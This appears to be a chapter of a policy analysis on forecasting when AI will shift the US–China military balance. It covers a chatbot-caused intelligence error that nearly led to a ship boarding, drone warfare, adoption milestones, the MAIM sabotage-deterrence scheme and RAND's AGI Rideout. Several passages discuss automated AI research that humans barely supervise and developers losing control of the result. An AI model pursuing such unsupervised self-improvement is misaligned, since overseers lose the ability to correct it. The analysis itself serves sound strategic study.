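In a September 2026 column for The Intercept, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Sam Biddle (2026) describes a near miss at sea. He argues that the technology industry worries about imaginary disasters and ignored this real one, which he thinks could have led to human extinction. The facts come from CNN and support a smaller claim.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN the military planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the interception,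 officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

AI contributed at two points. A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo after reportedly combining public information with classified signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the mistake look like conventional analysis. People proposed, planned and ordered the boarding, and other people stopped it. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that AI made any of those decisions.

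The claim that the episode "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source. Boarding a Chinese merchant ship by force would have been a serious provocation, but both governments would still have had many chances to hold back. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions, so the whole account depends on the four sources.

The incident is better evidence about crises than about the military balance, because it made neither country stronger. It shows that errors by AI far short of AGI can already affect decisions between nuclear powers. An operational command had fast AI analysis before it had a reliable way to check the results. CNN found that different parts of the US military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. If a planning milestone measured only speed,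 that command would already meet it.

### Conventional shifts without general AI

The war in Ukraine shows that a conventional military balance can shift without general AI. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Armoured columns that would once have broken through a thin line of infantry now seldom reach it, which shifted the balance by changing what Russia could win.

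Most of those drones had a human pilot and hardly any AI, and the AI that developers have added has been very narrow. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that software that steers a drone over the last stretch, after jamming has cut the pilot's signal, raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An army would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten, even though software that can follow a tank across a field for a few hundred metres is a very modest milestone.

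The same example is awkward for forecasts conditioned on any AI milestone, including narrow ones, because cheap motors, cameras and batteries caused most of the shift. It also comes from a single war in which both sides had drones and copied each other within months, so the shift favoured defenders in general more than it favoured either country.

AI may also be making ships and aircraft easier to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese company, MizarVision, claims to have located American equipment in the Middle East before the war with Iran and to have exposed the refuelling patterns of US carrier groups. It also says it can track the transport of American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific in real time. The company is promoting itself and does not disclose where its data come from. If even half of these claims are true, narrow software that recognises objects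 in commercial satellite pictures has made it harder for the US Navy to move unseen.

### Many milestones and many dates

An obvious objection to conditioning on narrower capabilities is that it produces several forecasts instead of one. A minister who asks when AI will change the military balance with China does not want separate dates for intrusion, drone guidance and judging Beijing's intentions.

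But a single date would have to average a cyber shift that may be close with a nuclear one that may never come. A minister may still reasonably want to know about a particular outcome, such as a successful landing on Taiwan, and a forecaster can combine narrow milestones to date it. If any one of several abilities would be enough, the earliest date counts. If the outcome needs all of them, the latest does. With invented dates:

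| Military effect | Abilities needed | Date when they are all available |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting a rival's supply network for a week | Persistent intrusion (2027) | 2027 |
| Stopping an armoured advance with few soldiers | Drone guidance under jamming (2029) | 2029 |
| A surprise campaign against a great power | Both of these and good judgement of the adversary (2035) | 2035 |

Each row still needs its own lag for the armed forces to make use of the abilities.

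A forecaster who combines uncertain dates for several abilities has to say how closely those abilities are linked. Suppose the forecaster gives each of three abilities a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. If they are independent, the chance of having all three by then is only 12.5 percent. If the same advances produce all of them, so that they arrive together or not at all, it is 50 percent. The best reply from those who favor AGI as the milestone is that if most abilities rise together, as Pruet and colleagues report for mathematics, coding and writing, one general milestone would do nearly as well as a dozen narrow ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, for example, are general-purpose models that turned out to be good at hacking. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is also close to the 4.2 months it derives from METR's results on software tasks.

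Hacking and programming are closely related, though, and examiners can score both automatically. Astra's own results show a gap between exploiting flaws and evading detection, which human hackers would consider parts of the same job. The gap between drafting an air plan and anticipating what a frightened opponent will do is probably wider. AGI works best as a milestone for outcomes like the one in the last row, where a state needs every ability at once and the date depends on the slowest one to develop. As a milestone for the cyber balance, AGI would come too late, possibly by several years.

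A list of narrow milestones omits whatever its author didn't think of, and arithmetic can't fix that. Probably few analysts in 2020 would have listed small racing drones with explosives taped to them. A forecaster can reduce the problem by reserving some probability for a shift in the military balance that comes from none of the listed abilities. The amount will be a guess, but leaving it out treats such a shift as impossible.

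## The case for adoption instead of an AI milestone

Every milestone discussed so far describes what an AI system can do. Some analysts think that no level of ability predicts military effects, because those effects depend on what armed forces do with the system. They would condition forecasts on adoption instead, roughly the second of RAND's three stages, and ask how many units have a system, know how to use it and have reorganised around it.

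### "AGI is not a milestone"

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave the best-known version of this view in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They begin with the Manhattan Project, for which a working bomb was a sensible milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its use had immediate consequences. They argue that the arrival of AGI would be open to doubt and would not have immediate consequences.

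They sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's effect on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. They put OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms people at most valuable work, in the first group, and say it describes the state of the world as much as the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Internal workings are hard to observe, and a company can train a model to pass tests without making it useful. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

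They also think AGI would have no immediate effect, because firms would still have to build products, train staff and reorganise. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. They distinguish capability, which is a property of the AI system, from power, which is the ability to change the world and depends on what people connect the system to. By that reasoning, a brilliant targeting model has no military power until an air force links it to sensors and weapons.

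Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that the first country with AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that AI secrets will leak because hundreds of thousands of people work on the technology, mostly in private companies. They put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and think such a lead matters little if AI's effects take decades. They say the real American advantage lies in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training. Elbaum (2026) similarly argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can copy the abilities of publicly released models without breaking into the Pentagon's systems.

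The 2025 essay states in a footnote that it does not analyse military AI. Its evidence comes from the economy, and applying that evidence to rivalry between great powers rests mostly on assumption. A productivity boom requires millions of firms to change how they work, but a navy might alter the military balance by refitting a few dozen submarines.

### How their view has changed

The essay built on a longer paper from April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. By November, they and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* had written a list of points on which they agreed, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

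Both sides agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted this would happen, because they expected AI to need slow feedback from the real world. A footnote quotes their earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

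A year later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation with four lines of work, the first of which is measuring progress towards self-improvement. The 2025 essay had covered the possibility of self-improvement in a few paragraphs. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. These results are only partly reassuring, because METR found a similar limit at Anthropic even as the pace of progress there roughly doubled.

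Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, which is their central claim. But they now criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking whether it could be eased. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know whether trials could be faster. A military forecaster can ask the same about weapons testing and procurement, and should not assume that adoption will take decades because it did for electricity.

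### How electricity changed military power

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) provides the main historical evidence for this position. It treats electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on changes in other technologies. Electricity reached armed forces through searchlights, telephones, gun controls and radio, none of which transformed war on its own. It also raised industrial output. Cheap electric power helped Britain, which had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, build 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

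Ding and Dafoe date several military uses of electricity. The last two columns below follow from their dates.

| Use | Related invention | First military version | Widespread use | Years from invention | Years from first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1888 | 1900 | 1914 | 26 | 14 |
| Radio in air forces | 1888 | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | 50 | About 20 |
| Electric gun firing in the British navy | 1886 | Early 1870s | 1914 (half the battle fleet) | 28 | About 40 |
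| Electric miniguns in the US Army | 1886 | 1950s | 1960s | About 80 | About 10 |

The lag varies from about 10 to 80 years, depending on the use and the starting point. In the third row, the navy had electric firing before the invention that Ding and Dafoe pair with it, so the starting point is hard to choose. Submarines, which had far fewer uses, spread faster. The first modern one appeared in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them by 1913.

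Comparing Britain with Russia helps explain why adoption matters more than being first. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, and its best submarines matched foreign ones, but it had a weak electrical industry and too few trained people. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned Russian marching orders from poorly protected communications and took 100,000 prisoners.

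Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that one case is limited evidence and that adoption may be getting faster. Their history also gives a reason to expect the military balance to shift before then, because partial adoption can be enough if the enemy has adopted less. Radio helped to decide the Battle of Tannenberg when even the British navy had only a patchy global network.

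*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, questions whether electricity is a good comparison for AI, because earlier technologies complemented human thought while AI imitates it. It adds that when institutions are slow to adopt a technology, their slowness is evidence about the institutions and not about the technology. That is a fair objection to calling AI normal, but it matters less here because a forecast of military power is largely a forecast about institutions.

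### Competition in war

Weisiger points out that opponents in war deliberately make themselves unpredictable, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Even a perfect intelligence would then lose a significant share of the time, which leads to a similar position.

Suppose an attacker can advance through either of two valleys, and the defender can put its reserve in only one. The attack succeeds 80 percent of the time in the empty valley and 20 percent of the time in the defended one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker wins half the time whichever valley it picks, and cleverer planning cannot improve on that. But if better troops and equipment raised the two chances to 90 and 40 percent, the attacker would win 65 percent of the time.

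The coin protects the defender only while the attacker cannot see where the reserve has gone. An attacker whose AI found the reserve half the time would win

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

or 65 percent, the same as with the better troops. Weisiger's argument is therefore stronger against superhuman planning than against superhuman reconnaissance. But reconnaissance needs sensors, and an armed force has to buy those and learn to use them.

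He also expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defences even harder to attack. A forecaster who counts only the attacker's new systems could predict a shift towards one state when both states have become harder to defeat. Military victory also may not produce the political result a state wants. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred form of government.

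### Conditions a forecaster could use

Forecasters who condition on adoption have to say what counts as adoption. The table shows an example for drones that can find targets under jamming, with invented thresholds.

| Sign of adoption | Checkable version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Systems bought in quantity | The state has taken delivery of 50,000 drones | They may stay in storage |
| Units trained and equipped | Half its combat brigades have the drones and have passed an exercise with them | An exercise is easier than a war |
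| Doctrine changed | The army has rewritten its manuals and reorganised its units around the drones | Documents can run ahead of practice |
| Use in combat | Several brigades have used the drones for 30 days against an enemy with jammers | The balance may already have shifted |

The forecaster can then condition on any of these signs, just as on an AI milestone. The condition should cover adoption by both China and the United States, since equal adoption might leave the military balance unchanged.

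The United States has already met the condition "AI used in combat", which shows why the wording matters. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used AI to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The pace of operations was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Yet Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success or fundamentally change how America fights.

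Official plans can also be misleading evidence of adoption. In January 2026, a Pentagon strategy required the department's organisations to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release and set a July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon missed the July deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. Counting the strategy as a change in doctrine would therefore have overstated adoption.

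Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, thinks AGI could bring strategic surprise only if armed forces integrate it into their capabilities. CNAS similarly argues that states must convert AGI into power. Adoption is also easier to observe than the abilities of a secret model, because outsiders can photograph drones, count deliveries and watch exercises. This advantage is smaller for software because, as Dumbacher notes, bystanders cannot see information technology in use. A new targeting program, for example, could reach every headquarters without appearing in satellite images.

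Later milestones provide better evidence but less warning. Suppose that AI can guide the drones in 2029, a rival buys them in quantity in 2032, half its brigades are ready in 2034 and the balance shifts in 2035. A state that needs four years to build a defence will have two years to spare if it acts on the AI milestone. If it waits for the purchases, it will be a year late, and if it waits for the brigades, it will be three years late.

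Adoption in peacetime may also be a poor guide to adoption in war. Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to lower most of the barriers, because leaders would approve money and shorten reviews. Other barriers would remain. For example, the United States would need alternatives to Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones, and those alternatives do not yet exist. Britain's aircraft industry grew enormously during the First World War, but the growth took four years, and Steckler warns that there may not be that much time in the next war. A forecaster should therefore estimate adoption separately for peace and for war.

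### A cyber attack by a small unit

Conditions based on adoption work badly for attacks that require little adoption. One researcher and one AI model needed 60 hours to find the weakness in HAWK. A small military team might prepare an attack on a rival's power network in much the same way, without bulk purchases, new brigades or a new manual. The team would keep its work secret, so a forecaster watching for signs of adoption might see none until the attack itself.

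Weisiger regards cyber operations as the most plausible area in which AGI could greatly outperform people. He still doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because states protect critical systems by disconnecting them from outside networks, and AI has no reliable way around that. Attackers have sometimes reached such systems anyway. The Stuxnet program, which Dumbacher cites for slowing Iran's centrifuges, entered a plant with no internet connection, by most accounts on a removable drive. That took human help and long preparation, a kind of adoption that outsiders could not have counted.

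Supporters of conditioning on adoption can answer that the other forces needed to exploit such an attack are visible. This answer works for an invasion that begins with a cyber attack, but not when a state wants only to coerce a rival by cutting off its electricity. For the cyber balance, the ability to keep access to a network despite active defenders is a better condition than any of the four signs.

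### Whether capable AI speeds its own adoption

Adoption would also give little warning if capable AI made armed forces adopt it faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that more capable AI is adopted faster. It says Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying a tool to predict sepsis, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this kind of use has mostly bypassed institutions. People can consult a general AI much as they would a colleague, so they need little new equipment or training.

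The AI Futures Project says that adoption matters most by the military, AI laboratories and government. It expects superintelligence to help overcome obstacles to adoption, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, but concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories.

Armed forces already adopt some AI informally. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo nearly caused a boarding, and a forecaster who counted only purchases and manuals would have missed this kind of use. But armed forces can't adopt a fleet of underwater drones informally, the way an analyst can start using a chatbot right away. Steckler expects software to be simpler to build and scale than drones, though still subject to technical limits and institutional inertia. Hasty adoption can also backfire. Kane and Chaudhry warn that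 operators stop trusting a model, and then work around it, when nobody has mapped its failures.

If the claim is right, signs of adoption would appear close together and soon after the ability does, so forecasters would do better to watch the ability. They could check this by measuring the time between a model's release and its routine use by ordinary units, and comparing successive models. If that time shrinks only for office work, adoption remains the better condition for forecasts of the conventional balance. If it also shrinks for drones, maintenance and supply, forecasters should give more weight to what the newest models can do.

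## Military effects that come before the milestone

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, although Iran had never built a nuclear weapon. AI could also change military behaviour before the milestone is reached, because governments act on what they expect a rival to gain. Signs of adoption would not warn of an attack that came before armed forces had anything to adopt. The lag between the milestone and the military effect would then be negative, and a forecast that starts at the milestone would leave the effect out.

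Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a simple game to show when this might happen. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, and its rival must choose between fighting now, at a cost *c*, and waiting. If the rival waits, there is a probability *p* that the leading state will use its new power to threaten the rival's survival. Patell and Guest call this "trampling", and it would cost the rival *V*. The rival does better by fighting if

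*p* > *c* ÷ *V*

If trampling would cost it five times as much as a war, the threshold is 20 percent.

In the game, the decisive AI is certain to arrive. Real governments would be less sure. Patell and Guest list three things that rivals of the United States might doubt: that such an advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that it would use it to dominate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials put these chances at 50, 60 and 40 percent, each assuming the previous ones hold. The chance that all three hold is then 12 percent, so waiting is better than fighting. If the officials then see an impressive American model and raise the first two estimates to 70 and 90 percent, the combined chance rises to about 25 percent and fighting looks better, even though neither side's weapons have changed.

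The formula suggests that governments would take milder action before going to war. If *c* were a tenth as large for sabotage as for war, and sabotage worked equally well, the threshold would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent. Governments do not decide on war as neatly as the formula implies, however. Between nuclear powers, *c* could also come close to *V*, and then hardly any level of fear would justify an all-out attack.

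### The threat of sabotage and its trigger

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who described the "strategic monopoly" that superintelligence might bring, base a deterrence scheme on the relative ease of sabotage. They call the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project, so it has reason not to try. The rivals could start by secretly degrading the training of a model and go as far as physical attacks on data centres.

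The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to act first, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think AI projects are easy targets for now, because large data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

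Superintelligence Strategy expects sabotage to be triggered by an "intelligence recursion", which it defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's AI-assisted research. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is close to this, but it describes an ability rather than an activity. A company could have that ability and keep people in charge of its research, or it could start a recursion with a weaker AI. METR's October findings at Anthropic suggest that no recursion had started there, although Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

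The trigger comes before superintelligence because a state that already had superintelligence might be able to stop any attempt at sabotage, and perhaps disarm its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja also regard a recursion as the most plausible way for a state to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Humans would supervise very little of the work during a recursion, so the developer could lose control of the result, and that risk would give even its allies a reason to object. They say most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

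Hendrycks and his co-authors reject AGI as a trigger for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), calling it a "vacuous" threshold from which a rival could not learn what to avoid. They are less definite about narrow abilities. When a Lawfare host suggested in an interview that superhuman ability in cyber operations or biological weapons would be enough to set off MAIM, Hendrycks answered that it would depend.

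If the scheme describes what states would actually do, the first military effects of superintelligence would come around the start of automated research, and some would come earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. Both may already be doing so.

### Whether anyone could see the trigger

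Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, argues that neither Washington nor Beijing could reliably tell when to act. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but the decisive step might be a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American equivalents. Progress might also come too fast for spies to report in time, or in any one of a dozen or more laboratories. And a spy who can monitor a project can usually steal from it, so monitoring could start a confrontation.

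Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack what it took for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Some arithmetic shows how common the first mistake could be. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has begun a recursion. Its sources would raise the alarm in 80 percent of cases if the rival had, and in 10 percent if it had not. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

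(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

About 70 percent of alarms would be false. If the agency had initially put the probability at 50 percent, 11 percent would be false. The same intelligence report would therefore justify very different action depending on what officials already believed. A widely read forecast of automated research in 2027 could change those beliefs.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja think talks between governments could make the line clearer over time, and inspections could support earlier and safer lines. David Abecassis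 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years matters most in answering this objection.

The first part of the reply is fair, but it doesn't make the trigger easier to see. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could drive states to escalate early or by mistake. The comparison with cyberattacks is also weaker than it looks, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas a recursion could begin inside one company without any outward sign. Even METR and Anthropic, as described earlier, disagreed about whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. A vague line may well frighten both sides into caution, but it doesn't give forecasters a date. They should therefore spread the chance of sabotage over several years, including some before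 research is automated.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts the threat itself. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because it forces the developer to spend money and effort on protection. That might slow a race, but it falls far short of assured malfunction.

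### Wars that start from uncertainty

Rendall and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could lead to war before anyone has superintelligence. One is that governments may disagree about who is stronger, because they cannot count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are often misleading. A government might even enter a crisis without knowing that its systems had been hacked.

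Rendall and colleagues cite a 1995 article by James Fearon that explains why such disagreement is dangerous. Suppose two states dispute some islands, and a war would cost each of them 5 percent of what the islands are worth. If each correctly believes it has a 50 percent chance of winning, each will accept any deal that gives it at least 45 percent, so any split that gives each side between 45 and 55 percent is acceptable to both. If their forces stay the same but each thinks its chance is 60 percent, each will insist on at least 55 percent. Those demands add up to 110 percent, so no division of the islands can satisfy both.

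The other route is fear that the balance is about to shift. States have fought preventive wars for this reason before, but Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might lead a state to take a similar risk. The danger is greater because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

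Specialists differ widely on how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group led by RAND's Zachary Burdette at the low end. The argument that AGI is science fiction, at least, is losing force in Washington. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and CNAS now advises the government to rehearse when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI programme.

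Such thinking is less evident in Beijing. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Rendall and colleagues likewise find no clear public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

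### RAND's "AGI Rideout"

In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy that aims to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whoever gets there first. It would make the American AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. The strategy draws on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and it would not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

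It mainly disputes the belief that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. This belief affects behaviour whether or not it is true. Predd and colleagues reported that, in RAND's own exercises, the participants who held it wanted the more aggressive response.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, gives a longer list of the assumptions that Rideout questions. It is a second-hand account, so the details deserve some caution. According to the critique, supporters of a race assume that the United States will reliably reach AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals will not attack in the meantime, that the advantage will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. Rideout answers that armed forces and companies may take a long time to put AGI to use, and that fast followers may catch up. Each assumption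 may be plausible alone, but a strategy that needs all five is fragile. If the assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 percent.

The assumption about a lasting lead is probably the most important of the five. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes two views of whether an economic lead would last. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage wears away. In the second, AGI differs from earlier technologies and lets the leader entrench its position permanently. The blog's main criticism is that Rideout says too little about the second possibility. If AI improves itself fast enough, a country that rides out the transition may only delay its defeat.

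The critique also reports that Rideout would set up an intelligence centre to watch for destabilising uses of AI, but doubts that anyone can detect the approach of AGI. The critique calls this a contradiction. That charge seems too harsh, at least for weapons that need hardware, because a new network of undersea sensors is easier to spot than a change in how a laboratory trains its models. The charge is much stronger for cyber weapons.

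Rideout recommends protecting data centres, while MAIM's supporters want them to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. This is a real drawback of protection, but protection also limits the damage from a false alarm, and a government can begin it without knowing when AGI will arrive. Both advantages matter a good deal if alarms are as unreliable as the earlier arithmetic suggests.

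Mazarr would add promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. Patell and Guest explain why such promises are hard to believe. A state that plans to dominate its rivals has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early war, so it would make the same promises and the same sacrifices to look sincere. To deter it from breaking its word, the penalty would have to exceed the gains from dominance, which might be enormous. Even a sincere president might be succeeded by an aggressive one.

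Even so, the United States would not have to convince China that it was harmless. In the earlier example, Chinese officials thought there was a 40 percent chance that the United States would trample them if it could. If reassurance cut that to 30 percent, their overall estimate of the chance of being trampled would fall from 25 to 19 percent, just below the threshold for fighting.

### Real and believed shifts

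The believed balance, meaning what leaders think a state can win or deter now or soon, can shift even when the real balance does not. Patell and Guest think a decisive strategic advantage may well be impossible, yet a rival's fear of one could still lead to war. They also mention research on how Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power, although a Go program cannot do military tasks such as finding submarines.

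Suppose that country A reaches AGI in 2030 and that country B is its main rival. With invented dates, the two kinds of shift might look like this:

| Balance | Real shift | Shift in B's beliefs | Lag from AGI, real | Lag from AGI, believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2034: A can track most of B's submarines | 2028: B's leaders conclude that A soon will | 4 years | −2 years |
| Cyber | 2027: A gains hidden access to B's command network | 2031: B discovers the intruder | −3 years | 1 year |

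In the nuclear row, B reacts six years before it has lost anything. It might build more warheads, send more submarines to sea, or let an automated system decide when to launch, which Rendall and colleagues fear weaker states might do when they are losing ground. In the cyber row, B is for four years weaker than it thinks, and it might stand firm in a crisis when it should back down. A forecaster asked when AI will change the balance between A and B could defend 2027, 2028, 2031 or 2034.

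The dates also affect each other. If B's extra submarines are quieter and stay closer to home, A may still be unable to track them in 2034, and the real shift may never happen. A forecaster who had predicted the shift would look wrong, even though fear of it had changed B's forces and perhaps caused a crisis. If B instead responds in 2028 by sabotaging A's data centres, AGI may arrive several years late, and anyone who measures B's reaction from the new date will find an even longer negative lag.

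A shift in what states believe about the military balance may be easier to date than a shift in the balance itself, at least for nuclear forces. Outsiders can use satellite images to count new silos and the submarines missing from port, and governments publish budgets and doctrines. But outsiders have no such way to learn whether A's software could find those submarines, and A's own commanders may not know until they try. For cyber forces, even the change in belief may stay secret, because a state that finds an intruder in its command network has good reasons not to disclose it.

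## How to compare candidate milestones

In the invented rivalry between countries A and B, a forecaster could defend four different dates because each concerned a different balance, or a belief about one. Much of the dispute over AI milestones arises for the same reason. Analysts who focus on superintelligence usually have the nuclear balance in mind, while those who focus on autonomous hacking are thinking of the cyber balance. They may find that they agree once they say which balance they mean.

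The choice of milestone also depends on whether cognitive ability is enough to shift the military balance. Forecasters who think that clever ideas quickly become weapons will choose a milestone such as AGI, while those who think that factories, sea trials and training set the pace will prefer self-sufficient AI or a sign of adoption. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the challenges for an American national project to take control of AI worldwide, and it counts turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from developing the advanced AI. Barnett and Scher oppose such a project, so they have a reason to make the list long. But Aschenbrenner, whose essays helped to inspire the scenario, also had to argue separately that a lead in AI would become a decisive advantage.

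### The spacing of the milestones

The choice of milestone matters more when the milestones are further apart in time. The table compares two invented sequences of milestones and adds the same five-year lag to every date, as a careless forecaster might.

| Sequence | Superhuman AI Researcher | AGI | Superintelligence | Military dates with a five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2033 to 2035 |
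| Far apart | 2028 | 2040 | 2060 | 2033 to 2065 |

With the right lag for each milestone, all three would give the same military date. But nobody knows the right lags, and a forecaster who attaches a lag to the wrong milestone would be off by at most two years in the first row but could be off by 32 years in the second.

Spacing has a similar effect on probabilities. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2027 and 2047, and superintelligence always follows one year later. The probability that AGI but not superintelligence has arrived by the end of 2040 is then 5 percent, because AGI would have to arrive during 2040. If superintelligence follows ten years later instead, that probability rises to 50 percent.

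An analyst who expects AI to improve itself very quickly can therefore use whichever milestone is easiest to observe, but one who expects decades between milestones has to choose much more carefully. Agreeing on definitions would not settle which analyst is right. Sarma and colleagues list the speed of AI's gains as one of three main sources of disagreement about timelines, along with the limits of current methods and the speed at which AI spreads. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

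### Four tests

A milestone is useful for forecasting the military balance if it passes four tests:

1. Relevance: news of its arrival would change the probability of the military effect.
2. Recognition: people can tell that it has arrived, including people outside the company that built the AI.
3. Predictability: forecasters have some evidence about when it will arrive.
4. Warning: it arrives early enough for a government to do something about the effect.

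The tests favour different milestones. A successful disarming strike would be perfectly relevant to the nuclear balance but would give no warning. The sale of another million AI chips would be easy to recognise and predict but would hardly change anyone's forecast.

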